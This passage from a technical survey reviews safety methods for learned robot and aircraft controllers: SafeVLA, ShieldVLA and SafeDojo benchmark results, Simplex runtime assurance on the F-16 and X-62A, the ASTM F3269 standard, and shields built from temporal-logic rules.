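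The tests used houses the robot had not seen in training, with about 200 episodes per task and at most 600 steps per episode. The table gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe (task reward only) | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
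| FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' main result is an 83.58% cut in cost compared with FLaRe. This is the drop in total cost across the three tasks, from 62.8 to 10.3. The combined task accounts for more than two-thirds of FLaRe's total. They also report a relative gain of 3.85% in average success, which rose from 78% to 81%.

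The robots were also given tasks that were practically impossible. FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, because its robot kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. The SafeVLA robot often searched cautiously for a while and then stopped, which was the right response here, unlike in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10, but the average cost on the combined task was 8.1. Nearly every episode would have to fall just under 10 for both to be true, so the claim probably applies only to the easier tasks. The hardware evidence is also limited, because they published videos of a physical two-armed robot doing a pick-up task but no success or violation rates.

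### ShieldVLA: a learned safety value

A Lagrangian multiplier applies the same penalty to a violation wherever it occurs. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that this tends to make the robot too cautious while still allowing occasional serious violations. They want safety to affect learning only where the robot is in danger. This requires estimating the safety value, which is the worst safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can.

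A computer can't solve for that value on a grid when the state is a camera image. Tayal and Nambi train a neural network $Q$ to estimate it for each state $s$ and action $a$, using the equation

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] \Big\}$$

where $g(s)$ is the safety margin, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This resembles the safety-value equation from the first section, with two changes. It averages over possible next states, where the earlier equation assumed the worst disturbance, and it includes the discount. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits the discounted form to Fisac and colleagues and interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues.

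The discount makes it possible to learn the value by trial and error. Without it, if a robot is parked forever in a safe place with a margin of 1, its value $V$ only has to satisfy $V = \min\{1, V\}$. Every number up to 1 satisfies this, even −5, so a learner that starts with a wrong guess may never correct it. With the discount, the condition becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\min\{1, V\}$, and only $V = 1$ satisfies it. More generally, each full update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that standard trial-and-error methods need this property to guarantee convergence. Tayal and Nambi concede that the proof doesn't fully apply to neural networks trained on finite data.

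The discount also makes the learned safety value differ from the true one, as *Contract2Reach* (2026) points out. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash $k$ steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted equation gives $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which is positive if the crash is far enough away. ShieldVLA uses $\gamma = 0.95$ for a wheeled robot that acts ten times a second. With these margins, the value would be positive for an unavoidable crash 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds, away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting for the other robots, it would become positive at 69 steps.

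### The gate

Training uses the estimate as a switch. For each image $o$, the program evaluates the policy's average action $\bar a$ and compares the result with a threshold $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\zeta\, L_{\text{reward}} - \beta\,(1-\zeta)\, Q(o,\bar a)\,\big], \qquad \zeta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the estimate is above the threshold, the policy learns from task reward alone. Otherwise, the program leaves out reward and shifts the policy toward the small change in action that would raise $Q$ the most. The cart from the first section would learn only to arrive quickly when it was far from the wall, and only to return to safety once its estimated value had dropped to the threshold.

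The program still uses a cost budget to adjust the coefficient $\beta$, much like a Lagrangian multiplier. The coefficient affects only states that the gate classifies as unsafe, so it never makes the robot move more cautiously in open space.

The gate selects the data the policy learns from and is not used after training. A robot trained with ShieldVLA has no shield or other safety filter.

### Scoring hazards from pictures

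The equation needs a safety margin for every image, which a camera doesn't supply. Tayal and Nambi get it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. For the wheeled robot, the model scores each frame from 0 to 1 on five questions (weights in parentheses): how close the nearest obstacle is (5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether the robot is touching it (5), how much of it is hidden (2) and how little room there is to manoeuvre (3).

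A frame with an obstacle directly ahead might score 1.0 for heading, 0.6 for closeness, 0.3 for contact, 0 for hiddenness and 0.3 for lack of room. The weighted total is 9.4 out of 19. A standard statistical fit then converts totals into margins, which are positive for frames that look safe and negative for those that look unsafe. The fit needs only one yes-or-no label per episode, recording whether anything unsafe happened.

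The scores only weakly separate unsafe frames from safe ones. A common measure is the chance that the scorer ranks a random unsafe frame as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 160 selected frames from the wheeled robot, the five questions scored 0.512. A larger model then looked at pairs of frames that the scorer had ranked wrongly and proposed two more questions, which raised the figure to 0.608. In the Safety-CHORES houses, the figure was 0.548.

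The labels partly explain that last figure, because one violation marks every frame of its episode as unsafe. The prompt may also contribute, because it includes the claim that the simulator has detected a violation, which is untrue of most frames. The scores reflected larger differences to some extent, since their rank correlation with the cost of the episode was 0.27.

### Results in five environments

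Tayal and Nambi tested the method on a simulated car seen from above, a TurtleBot wheeled robot, two Safety-CHORES tasks and a Franka robot arm that reaches past a cylinder. The car uses a small purpose-built network, and the other robots use full vision-language-action models. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal without any violations. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost over 200 episodes.

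| Method | Car | TurtleBot | CHORES navigation | CHORES fetch | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 8% / 45.7 | 30% / 22.2 | 45% / 13.2 | 15% / 14.1 | 10% / 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 22% / 2.66 | 34% / 14.6 | 59% / 1.82 | 34% / 8.98 | 34% / 13.4 |
| VisionCBF (runtime filter) | 18% / 1.31 | 38% / 12.1 | 24% / 1.22 | 18% / 6.34 | 29% / 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 32% / 1.3 | 54% / 6.90 | 68% / 1.44 | 49% / 5.50 | 45% / 3.50 |

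SafeVLA's success rate in the navigation task is 59% under the stricter definition of success, compared with 86.5% in Zhang and colleagues' own test, though its cost is almost the same in both. This suggests that roughly a quarter of its runs reach the goal after at least one violation.

ShieldVLA has a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in every environment. Its success rate is 13 points higher on average. Its cost is 47% lower when the reductions are averaged across environments and 55% lower when the costs are summed first, and neither figure matches the 57% in the paper's summary. ShieldVLA exceeded its training cost budgets on the TurtleBot (6.9 against 3.0) and the Franka arm (3.5 against 2.0), although TurtleBot test episodes could last four times as long as training episodes.

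VisionCBF uses camera images to correct the original policy's actions at runtime, without changing the policy itself. Its cost was lower than SafeVLA's in all five environments, and it was the lowest of all in the navigation task. But its success rate in that task was 24%, about half that of the robot with no safety training. Its costs were also well above zero, so the filter was far from guaranteeing safety.

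Tayal and Nambi also tested ShieldVLA on the TurtleBot without its gate, using the learned safety value as an ordinary penalty. Success fell from 54% to 33%, while cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. SafeVLA had 34% success and a cost of 14.6 on the same robot. The learned value therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate for most of the gain in success, at least on this robot.

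Tayal and Nambi also replaced the image scores with a plain collision signal. Success dropped from 54% to 31% on the TurtleBot and from 45% to 25% on the arm, but cost fell by more than half on both. Navigation hardly changed. On the fetch task, the plain signal raised success from 49% to 60% and cost from 5.5 to 7.1. Tayal and Nambi write that the plain signal collapses performance in three of the four environments, but their results show a clear loss in two. The image scores are useful where no collision detector exists, and they made some robots less overcautious, but they weren't better in every environment.

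### SafeDojo: practising in a predicted video

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) counts 4,282 unsafe runs in the training of a single SafeVLA policy, which would be real collisions on a physical robot. SafeDojo moves training into a learned video simulator. A video-generation network takes the current images and the next eight planned actions and predicts the eight frames that would follow. A classifier checks each predicted frame for task success, and a small network estimates the probability that each action will make the robot touch an obstacle.

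For each group of four tasks, the researchers built the simulator and the contact estimator from 1,500 runs recorded in an ordinary physics simulator, half of them with collisions. The policy then trains in the learned simulator. It generates 16 runs from each starting point, and training favours those with more reward and less cost than the average of the 16. A Lagrangian multiplier sets the balance between reward and cost. A run's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so brief dangerous moments still count in a long run that is otherwise safe.

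The researchers tested SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target object. These are averages over 16 tasks:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Completed with no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS (runtime filter) | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

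Most of SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks, as it avoided collisions only slightly more often. On a second set of layouts, with obstacles further along the robot's path, the two scored 49.6% and 49.5%. The difference was much larger on physical Franka arms, where SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without contact and SafeVLA completed 18. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because each task had only ten trials.

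The adaptive multiplier still needed a good starting value. On one task, safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The starting value mattered because training lasted for at most 100 updates. The imagined cost ended at half its budget, but more than a quarter of the test episodes still included a collision. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget in imagination doesn't establish that the robot meets a cost limit in use.

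### Hazards nobody scored, and no check at runtime

Like the proof about the cart, a cost limit covers only what somebody specified. None of SafeVLA's five hazards involves a person. Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the training extends to unlisted hazards by having GPT-4, a language model, review records of unsafe runs and suggest new categories, such as getting stuck in doorways or spinning on the spot. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five definitions covered 95% to 100% of the violations in each new category, so the robot had in effect trained against most of them.

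A limit on total cost can hide an increase even in a hazard it counts. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA cut both sharply, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 per episode under FLaRe to 0.065 under SafeVLA. Over 200 episodes, that would be 4 violations against 13, few enough for chance to explain the difference. Still, a limit on the total would allow more of these contacts if other violations fell, because touching a gas canister adds the same cost as bumping a wall. Zhang and colleagues list weighting hazards by severity as future work.

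Image scoring makes it easier to add hazards because a new one needs only a new question, but someone still has to think of the hazard. When Tayal and Nambi had the larger model generate questions, they covered obstacle overlap and closeness for the TurtleBot, and obstruction and closeness for the house robot. These were all variations on hazards already in the list. SafeDojo's cost includes only contact with an obstacle, not how hard the robot hits it.

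The finished policies also have no backup when conditions change. When Zhang and colleagues altered the colours, lighting or materials in the test houses, SafeVLA's cost for finding objects rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the training limit of 2.3. ShieldVLA did better in similar tests, which Tayal and Nambi attribute to the gate triggering earlier when the images are unfamiliar. That can't be the reason, because the gate doesn't operate on the deployed robot, where any caution has to come from the policy itself.

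*VLSA* (2025), the paper that introduced AEGIS, criticizes SafeVLA for having no explicit means of enforcing limits while the robot runs. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight. Both runtime filters in these comparisons prevented many violations but also left many tasks unfinished. However, the researchers had attached each filter to a policy that had never trained under a cost limit. They didn't test one on SafeVLA or ShieldVLA, whose policies should need less correction.

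## Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16: a monitor that hands control to a backup

The F-16 fighter has the kind of runtime check that the SafeVLA and ShieldVLA robots lack. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) intervenes only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, taking control from the pilot and pulling up. The US Air Force has flown with it since 2014. The planner here is a human pilot, but since December 2022 the Air Force has used a related arrangement to let learned policies fly a modified F-16, the X-62A.

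### Simplex: proving the backup instead of the planner

Both aircraft follow the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a capable but unverified main controller, a simple, verified backup, and a switch that hands over control while the backup can still succeed. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha and a 2001 paper, while *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it a few years earlier. The backup is a different program from the main controller because identical copies share any design fault, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

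The switch works with a recoverable set $R$, the states from which the backup can avoid failure for ever. Let $\Delta$ be the time between two checks. The planner keeps control in state $x$ only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,\Delta]}(x) \subseteq R$$

where the left-hand side contains every state the aircraft could get into before the next check, whatever the planner commands. The step-by-step argument that Hsu and colleagues make for filters in general then applies: an aircraft that starts in $R$ either passes the test and is still in $R$ at the next check, or fails it and hands over while the backup can still succeed.

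This argument holds whether the planner is a neural network, a novice or a program full of bugs. Engineers have to prove only that the backup works from every state in $R$ and that the switch applies the test correctly. This is much less work than verifying a learned controller by testing, which could take hundreds of billions of hours according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex for learned controllers because complete verification of realistic ones is not yet possible.

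The proof rests on assumptions about the rest of the machine, and a better planner can't make up for an error in any of them. The sensors must measure the aircraft's state to within a known error, because if the altitude reading is 100 m too high, the switch will test the wrong state. The model used to calculate $R$ must not overstate what the backup can do. The computer must finish the check and the backup must take effect within the time the calculation allows.

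Engineers disagree about whether the backup must be proven safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup, the monitor and the switch in advance, and another that assumes nothing about the backup and checks its plans during operation. In the second approach, the computer predicts the path that would result from the planner's next command followed by the backup's response. If the whole path is safe, the computer saves it and allows the command. Otherwise it follows the last safe path it saved. A poor backup therefore limits the planner's freedom somewhat but doesn't cause a crash. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that this method keeps the system safe and apply it to groups of simulated F-16s. Neural networks flew the aircraft and sometimes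 gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The proof depends on an accurate model for predicting the paths.

### Predicting the pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call ground collisions the leading cause of F-16 fatalities and note that hard turns can make a pilot pass out. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the system has to be able to fly the aircraft itself.

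Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). If the predicted path clears the terrain by a set buffer, the system does nothing. When the buffer is about to disappear, the system takes control and performs the recovery. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, and the pilot can cancel the recovery at any time.

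Singletary and colleagues give a general formula for this type of check:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{ h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state the aircraft would reach after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and $h$ is the safety margin, which for an F-16 would be its height above the terrain minus the buffer. The term with $h_b$ checks that after $T$ seconds the aircraft is in a state where it can stay safe, such as steady level flight. The current state is safe if $h_I$ is not negative. Because $h_I$ measures safety for one particular manoeuvre, the computer needs to simulate only one path rather than search every possible escape.

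A simplified calculation shows how late the trigger can be. For an aircraft diving at angle $\gamma$ and constant speed $v$, with its wings level, a pull-up at $n$ times gravity uses up a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) loses 210 m of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. If it is banked and needs a second to roll level first, it loses another 125 m. Over flat ground, with no buffer, the recovery must then start at 335 m, about 2.7 seconds before impact, compared with 210 m, or 1.7 seconds, if the wings are already level.

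### Why the system waits

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked avoiding collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The recovery is a violent manoeuvre that can itself cause harm. If a position error triggered it in close formation, the aircraft could hit its neighbour. A system that follows this ranking has to stay inactive when its data are unreliable, even though that leaves the pilot unprotected.

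The second requirement rules out a generous safety margin, because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. In the example above, a trigger three seconds early would come at 585 m even with the wings level. If a pilot planned to pull out at 500 m, which is more than twice the necessary height, the system would take control on every attack. Pilots call such unwanted activations nuisance triggers, and they learn to distrust a system that produces them and turn it off. A system that would prevent 99% of ground collisions when on prevents only about half of them if pilots switch it off on half their flights, so a system that prevents 90% and is always left on is safer.

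The designers therefore aimed for a trigger later than the moment when an alert pilot would have pulled up, so that the system would rarely interrupt a pilot who knows what they are doing. This leaves little room for error. In the same dive, an unexpected half-second delay uses up 62 m of altitude. If a heavy load limits the aircraft to 4 g, the pull-up needs 278 m instead of 210 m. A buffer can cover such errors, but it also moves the trigger earlier, so reducing nuisance triggers without adding risk requires predicting the recovery more accurately.

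Once the recovery starts, the system completes it. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of monitor latched because it keeps control until some condition is met, which avoids chattering (rapid switching between controllers). A pull-up is also a suitable backup because it is nearly always better than hitting the ground. Other machines have riskier fallbacks. A car, for example, can injure someone by stopping or pulling over.

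### Flight tests and saves

Engineers had to test both whether the system would prevent crashes and whether it would interfere with normal flying. On some flights, test pilots dived at the ground or at hillsides and left the recovery to the computer. On others, they flew low over rough terrain as they would on a mission. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, did this work over several decades, first on a research F-16 and then, around 2010, with the version of the system intended for regular service.

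The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in its newer F-16s in late 2014. Within months it was credited with its first save, on a combat mission over Syria. The best-known case came in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft went into a steep dive, and his instructor, in another F-16, radioed him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out. By spring 2019 it had been credited with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the total has risen since.

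Counting a save means judging afterwards that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The total also leaves out the pilots the system failed to save. Still, the US Navy evidently finds the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will put the system in its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft.

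### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 it became a test bed for learned policies, called agents. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the programme and had four developers fly different agents against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in the first dogfights against a human pilot in a real F-16.

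Some of the limits were part of the training. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents consistently beat human pilots in those simulations, but the developers had to add structural limits before real flights. Shield AI, one of the developers, describes another limit in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, so the engineers added a rule to the training that tied closing speed to distance. The company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety.

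Other limits applied regardless of what the agent had learned. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits allow a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than a normal F-16 can handle. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and "then they slowly get better". Shield AI also lists conditions for stopping a dogfight, such as descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

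On the X-62A, a learned agent is the planner and a human pilot is the final backup, the reverse of the arrangement on an ordinary F-16 with Auto-GCAS. Nobody can verify a pilot in the way Simplex requires, so the aircraft's safety depends partly on the pilot's skill and on the room left for recovery.

The arrangement gave engineers one of the main benefits of Simplex, the ability to change the planner without proving it safe again. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the safety trips let a team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base, home of the Test Pilot School, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

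The published results of the dogfighting programme are good but incomplete. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights. According to a DARPA video quoted by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Neither statement includes the number of automatic safety trips, which would show how often the agents came close to a limit. Shield AI says its own aim is "near-zero" safety violations.

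In later tests in the autumn of 2025, at least five agents flew the X-62A on about six flights in a project called Have Remy, in which they had to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over when an agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters. One agent surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats. A monitor that checks only numerical limits would not stop a strange manoeuvre that stays within them.

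In April 2026, agents flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), an official announcement, reports that a parallel project tested new safety rules meant to keep agents within limits chosen by the user, but it gives no test results. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

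The X-62A has also carried a filter that adjusts commands instead of switching to a backup. Singletary and colleagues tested it in fourteen scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time.

### The same layers on a drone

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot in the cockpit, so more depends on the automatic layers. In July 2023 learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone. Before the flight, the test team looked for gaps in the drone's protection. Bowers and Thomas (2024) report the results in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. In STPA, a hazard analysis method, analysts list the commands that could be dangerous in some situation and trace how each might come about. The team treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, as Simplex treats a planner.

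The drone's agents had trained in simulation to stay within limits. A command limiter clipped their roll-rate, g and throttle commands to fixed ranges, and a separate mechanism disabled an agent if the aircraft went outside its altitude or speed limits. A remote pilot could also disable the agent at any time.

The command limiter checked each command separately, so it couldn't catch a dangerous combination of permissible ones. It also had no memory, so an agent could roll left and right in growing swings, and every command would pass as long as it stayed within the range.

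The team couldn't easily change the automatic cut-off's altitude and speed limits, so they could only test it in flight by taking the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set a higher minimum altitude and checked safely that the cut-off worked there. The remote pilot's display could also show "autonomy mode" when the agent wasn't in control, and a pilot can't be a reliable backup without knowing who is flying.

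These automatic protections were part of a wider safety framework that also included test procedures, such as briefing the team on possible unsafe behaviour. Bowers and Thomas judge the framework effective overall but imperfect. Extra test procedures could cover the gaps, but some solutions were improvised because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing this analysis while engineers can still change the design.

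### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM, a standards organization whose committees include manufacturers and regulators, has published an aviation standard for this type of monitor. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) uses the term run-time assurance for the combination of monitor, switch and backup, and offers it as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. That function can be a learned controller or, as ASTM notes, an off-the-shelf product that was not developed to aerospace standards.

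In the standard's architecture, one component checks the incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with defined boundaries, and a switch selects either the complex function or a recovery function. The developer has to determine where the safe boundaries lie and how much of the complex function's possible misbehaviour the monitor covers. ASTM also requires the run-time assurance components to meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. The monitor, switch and recovery function need much stricter evidence if a failure could destroy the aircraft than if it would only end a mission early.

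F3269 doesn't prescribe a universal altitude limit or reaction time, because those depend on the aircraft and its use. An F-16 and a small delivery drone could both follow it with very different boundaries. The XQ-58A's command limiter would probably have had trouble meeting the requirement to establish coverage, since each command could be within its limits while the aircraft rolled further out of control.

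## Shields: monitors built from rules in temporal logic

A shield is a safety filter that a program builds from a model of the robot's surroundings and a rule written in formal logic. The designer states in the rule what must never happen, and the program computes which actions could lead to it. By contrast, engineers designed the F-16's ground-collision monitor by hand, around one hazard and one escape manoeuvre.

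### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about sequences of events. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→). It also has operators for time, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define as follows:

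- $G\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at every step from now on.
- $F\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- $X\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$: $\psi$ becomes true at some point, and $\varphi$ is true until then.

The main method for building shields comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One of their test robots moves around a simulated grid and has to obey two rules. It must never crash, and it must never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. With $b$ for "the robot is on a bomb", the rules in symbols are

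$$G\,\neg\text{crash} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\,\neg(b \wedge X b \wedge X X b)$$

Both are safety rules, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Eventually reach the charger" ($F\,\text{charger}$) is not a safety rule, because however long the robot has taken, it might still get there. A shield can't force the robot to reach the charger, but it can keep the robot out of states from which the charger is unreachable, such as being far away with a nearly flat battery.

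Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and lets the designer add time limits. It also gives each formula a numerical score, called its robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfied the rule and negative if it broke it. If $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person at time $t$, the rule "always stay more than 0.5 m away" and its score are

$$\varphi = G\,(d > 0.5), \qquad \rho(\varphi) = \min_t d(t) - 0.5$$

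A robot whose closest distance is 0.7 m scores +0.2, and one whose closest distance is 0.4 m scores −0.1. For "eventually", the score uses the best moment instead of the worst. The rule "get within 0.1 m of the shelf in the next 60 seconds", written with $F_{[0,60]}$, scores 0.1 minus the smallest distance to the shelf in that minute. When "and" joins two rules, the combined rule gets the lower of their two scores.

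The safety margin from the first section is one such quantity. The safety value is the best score the robot can still guarantee for the rule "always keep the margin at zero or above."

STL is more precise than LTL but harder to compute with. Tumova and colleagues explain that a program can generally determine whether a controller exists that satisfies an LTL rule in a finite model, but that the same problem is generally undecidable for STL, meaning no program can solve every case. The shields described here therefore use LTL and a finite map. Robots with continuous states usually need other types of filter.

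### From a rule to a list of safe actions

The construction has four steps. First, the program turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the robot's history one step at a time and stores only what the rule requires. For the bomb rule, the automaton counts consecutive steps on a bomb and resets the count when the robot steps off. It has states for counts of zero, one and two, and an error state for three.

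The second step is to combine the automaton with a coarse model of the surroundings. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the location of the goal, but it must include everything the surroundings could do that might affect safety. Each combined state records the situation in the model and the automaton's memory.

The program then treats the combined model as a game between the robot and its surroundings. In state $s$, the robot picks an action $a$, the surroundings pick a response $w$, and the next state is $f(s,a,w)$. The robot loses if it ever reaches an error state. The program starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that aren't errors, and repeatedly removes those from which the surroundings could force the robot out of the set:

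$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some } a,\ f(s,a,w) \in W_k \text{ for every } w \,\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the winning region $W$, which is the safe set from the first section, calculated on a finite map. For each state in $W$, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the robot in $W$ whatever the surroundings do.

A small example, simplified from one in Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows the whole calculation. A delivery drone flies over a grid of four columns and four rows. Column 4 has a building in rows A to C and a landing pad in row D. At each step, the drone can hover or fly one cell north, south or east. The west wind is too strong to fly against, and whenever the drone hovers or flies north or south, a gust may also push it one cell east. The only rule is $G\,\neg\text{crash}$,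 which requires no memory, so each game state is just the drone's cell.

In the first round, the program removes 3A and 3B, because every action there could lead into the building on the next step. Flying north from 3B, for instance, leads to 3C in still air but to 4C in a gust. The program keeps 3C, because flying north from there leads to 3D or the landing pad. In the second round, it removes 2A, because flying north from there could lead to 3B and both other actions could lead to 3A. It removes nothing in the third round. The table shows the actions the shield allows, with north at the top.

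| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | south, east, hover | south, east, hover | east, hover | landing pad |
| **C** | north, south, east, hover | north, east, hover | north | building |
| **B** | north, east, hover | north | removed in round 1 | building |
| **A** | north | removed in round 2 | removed in round 1 | building |

The shield forbids hovering in 1A, even though the building is three columns away. A gust could push the drone to 2A, and from there the wind could force it into the building within two more steps. The shield does this however rare such gusts are, because the game ignores probabilities.

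Rules that depend on past events produce larger games. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The rules don't specify a maximum level for opening the valve, but the resulting shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

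Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if the surroundings, as modelled, could then cause a violation that the robot couldn't prevent. A monitor built around a single manoeuvre, like the F-16's, is more restrictive in principle. The shield is less restrictive because it examines every state, which takes a lot of computation. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but five forklifts that could each be in any of 100 cells give ten billion combinations. An earlier survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), describes a shield that analyses only the next few steps while the robot is running. This avoids a huge table of every state, but the analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so the robot may have to stop and wait for it.

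### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the planner chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first type preemptive and the second post-posed. If the drone is in 2B, a preemptive shield gives the planner only one option, north. A post-posed shield lets the planner choose freely and, if it chooses to hover, makes the drone fly north instead.

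A shield that offers the planner a list of safe actions lets it pick the most useful one, but not every learning algorithm can accept such a list. A shield that corrects unsafe actions works with any planner, including an already trained policy that has no information about the shield. However, the replacement action may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the planner rank several actions, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

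Correction also complicates learning, because the reward comes from an action the learner didn't choose. If the training program penalizes the rejected action, the learner tends to stop proposing it, but the final policy may still propose it occasionally. If the program gives the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned, the learner doesn't learn to avoid it. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out.

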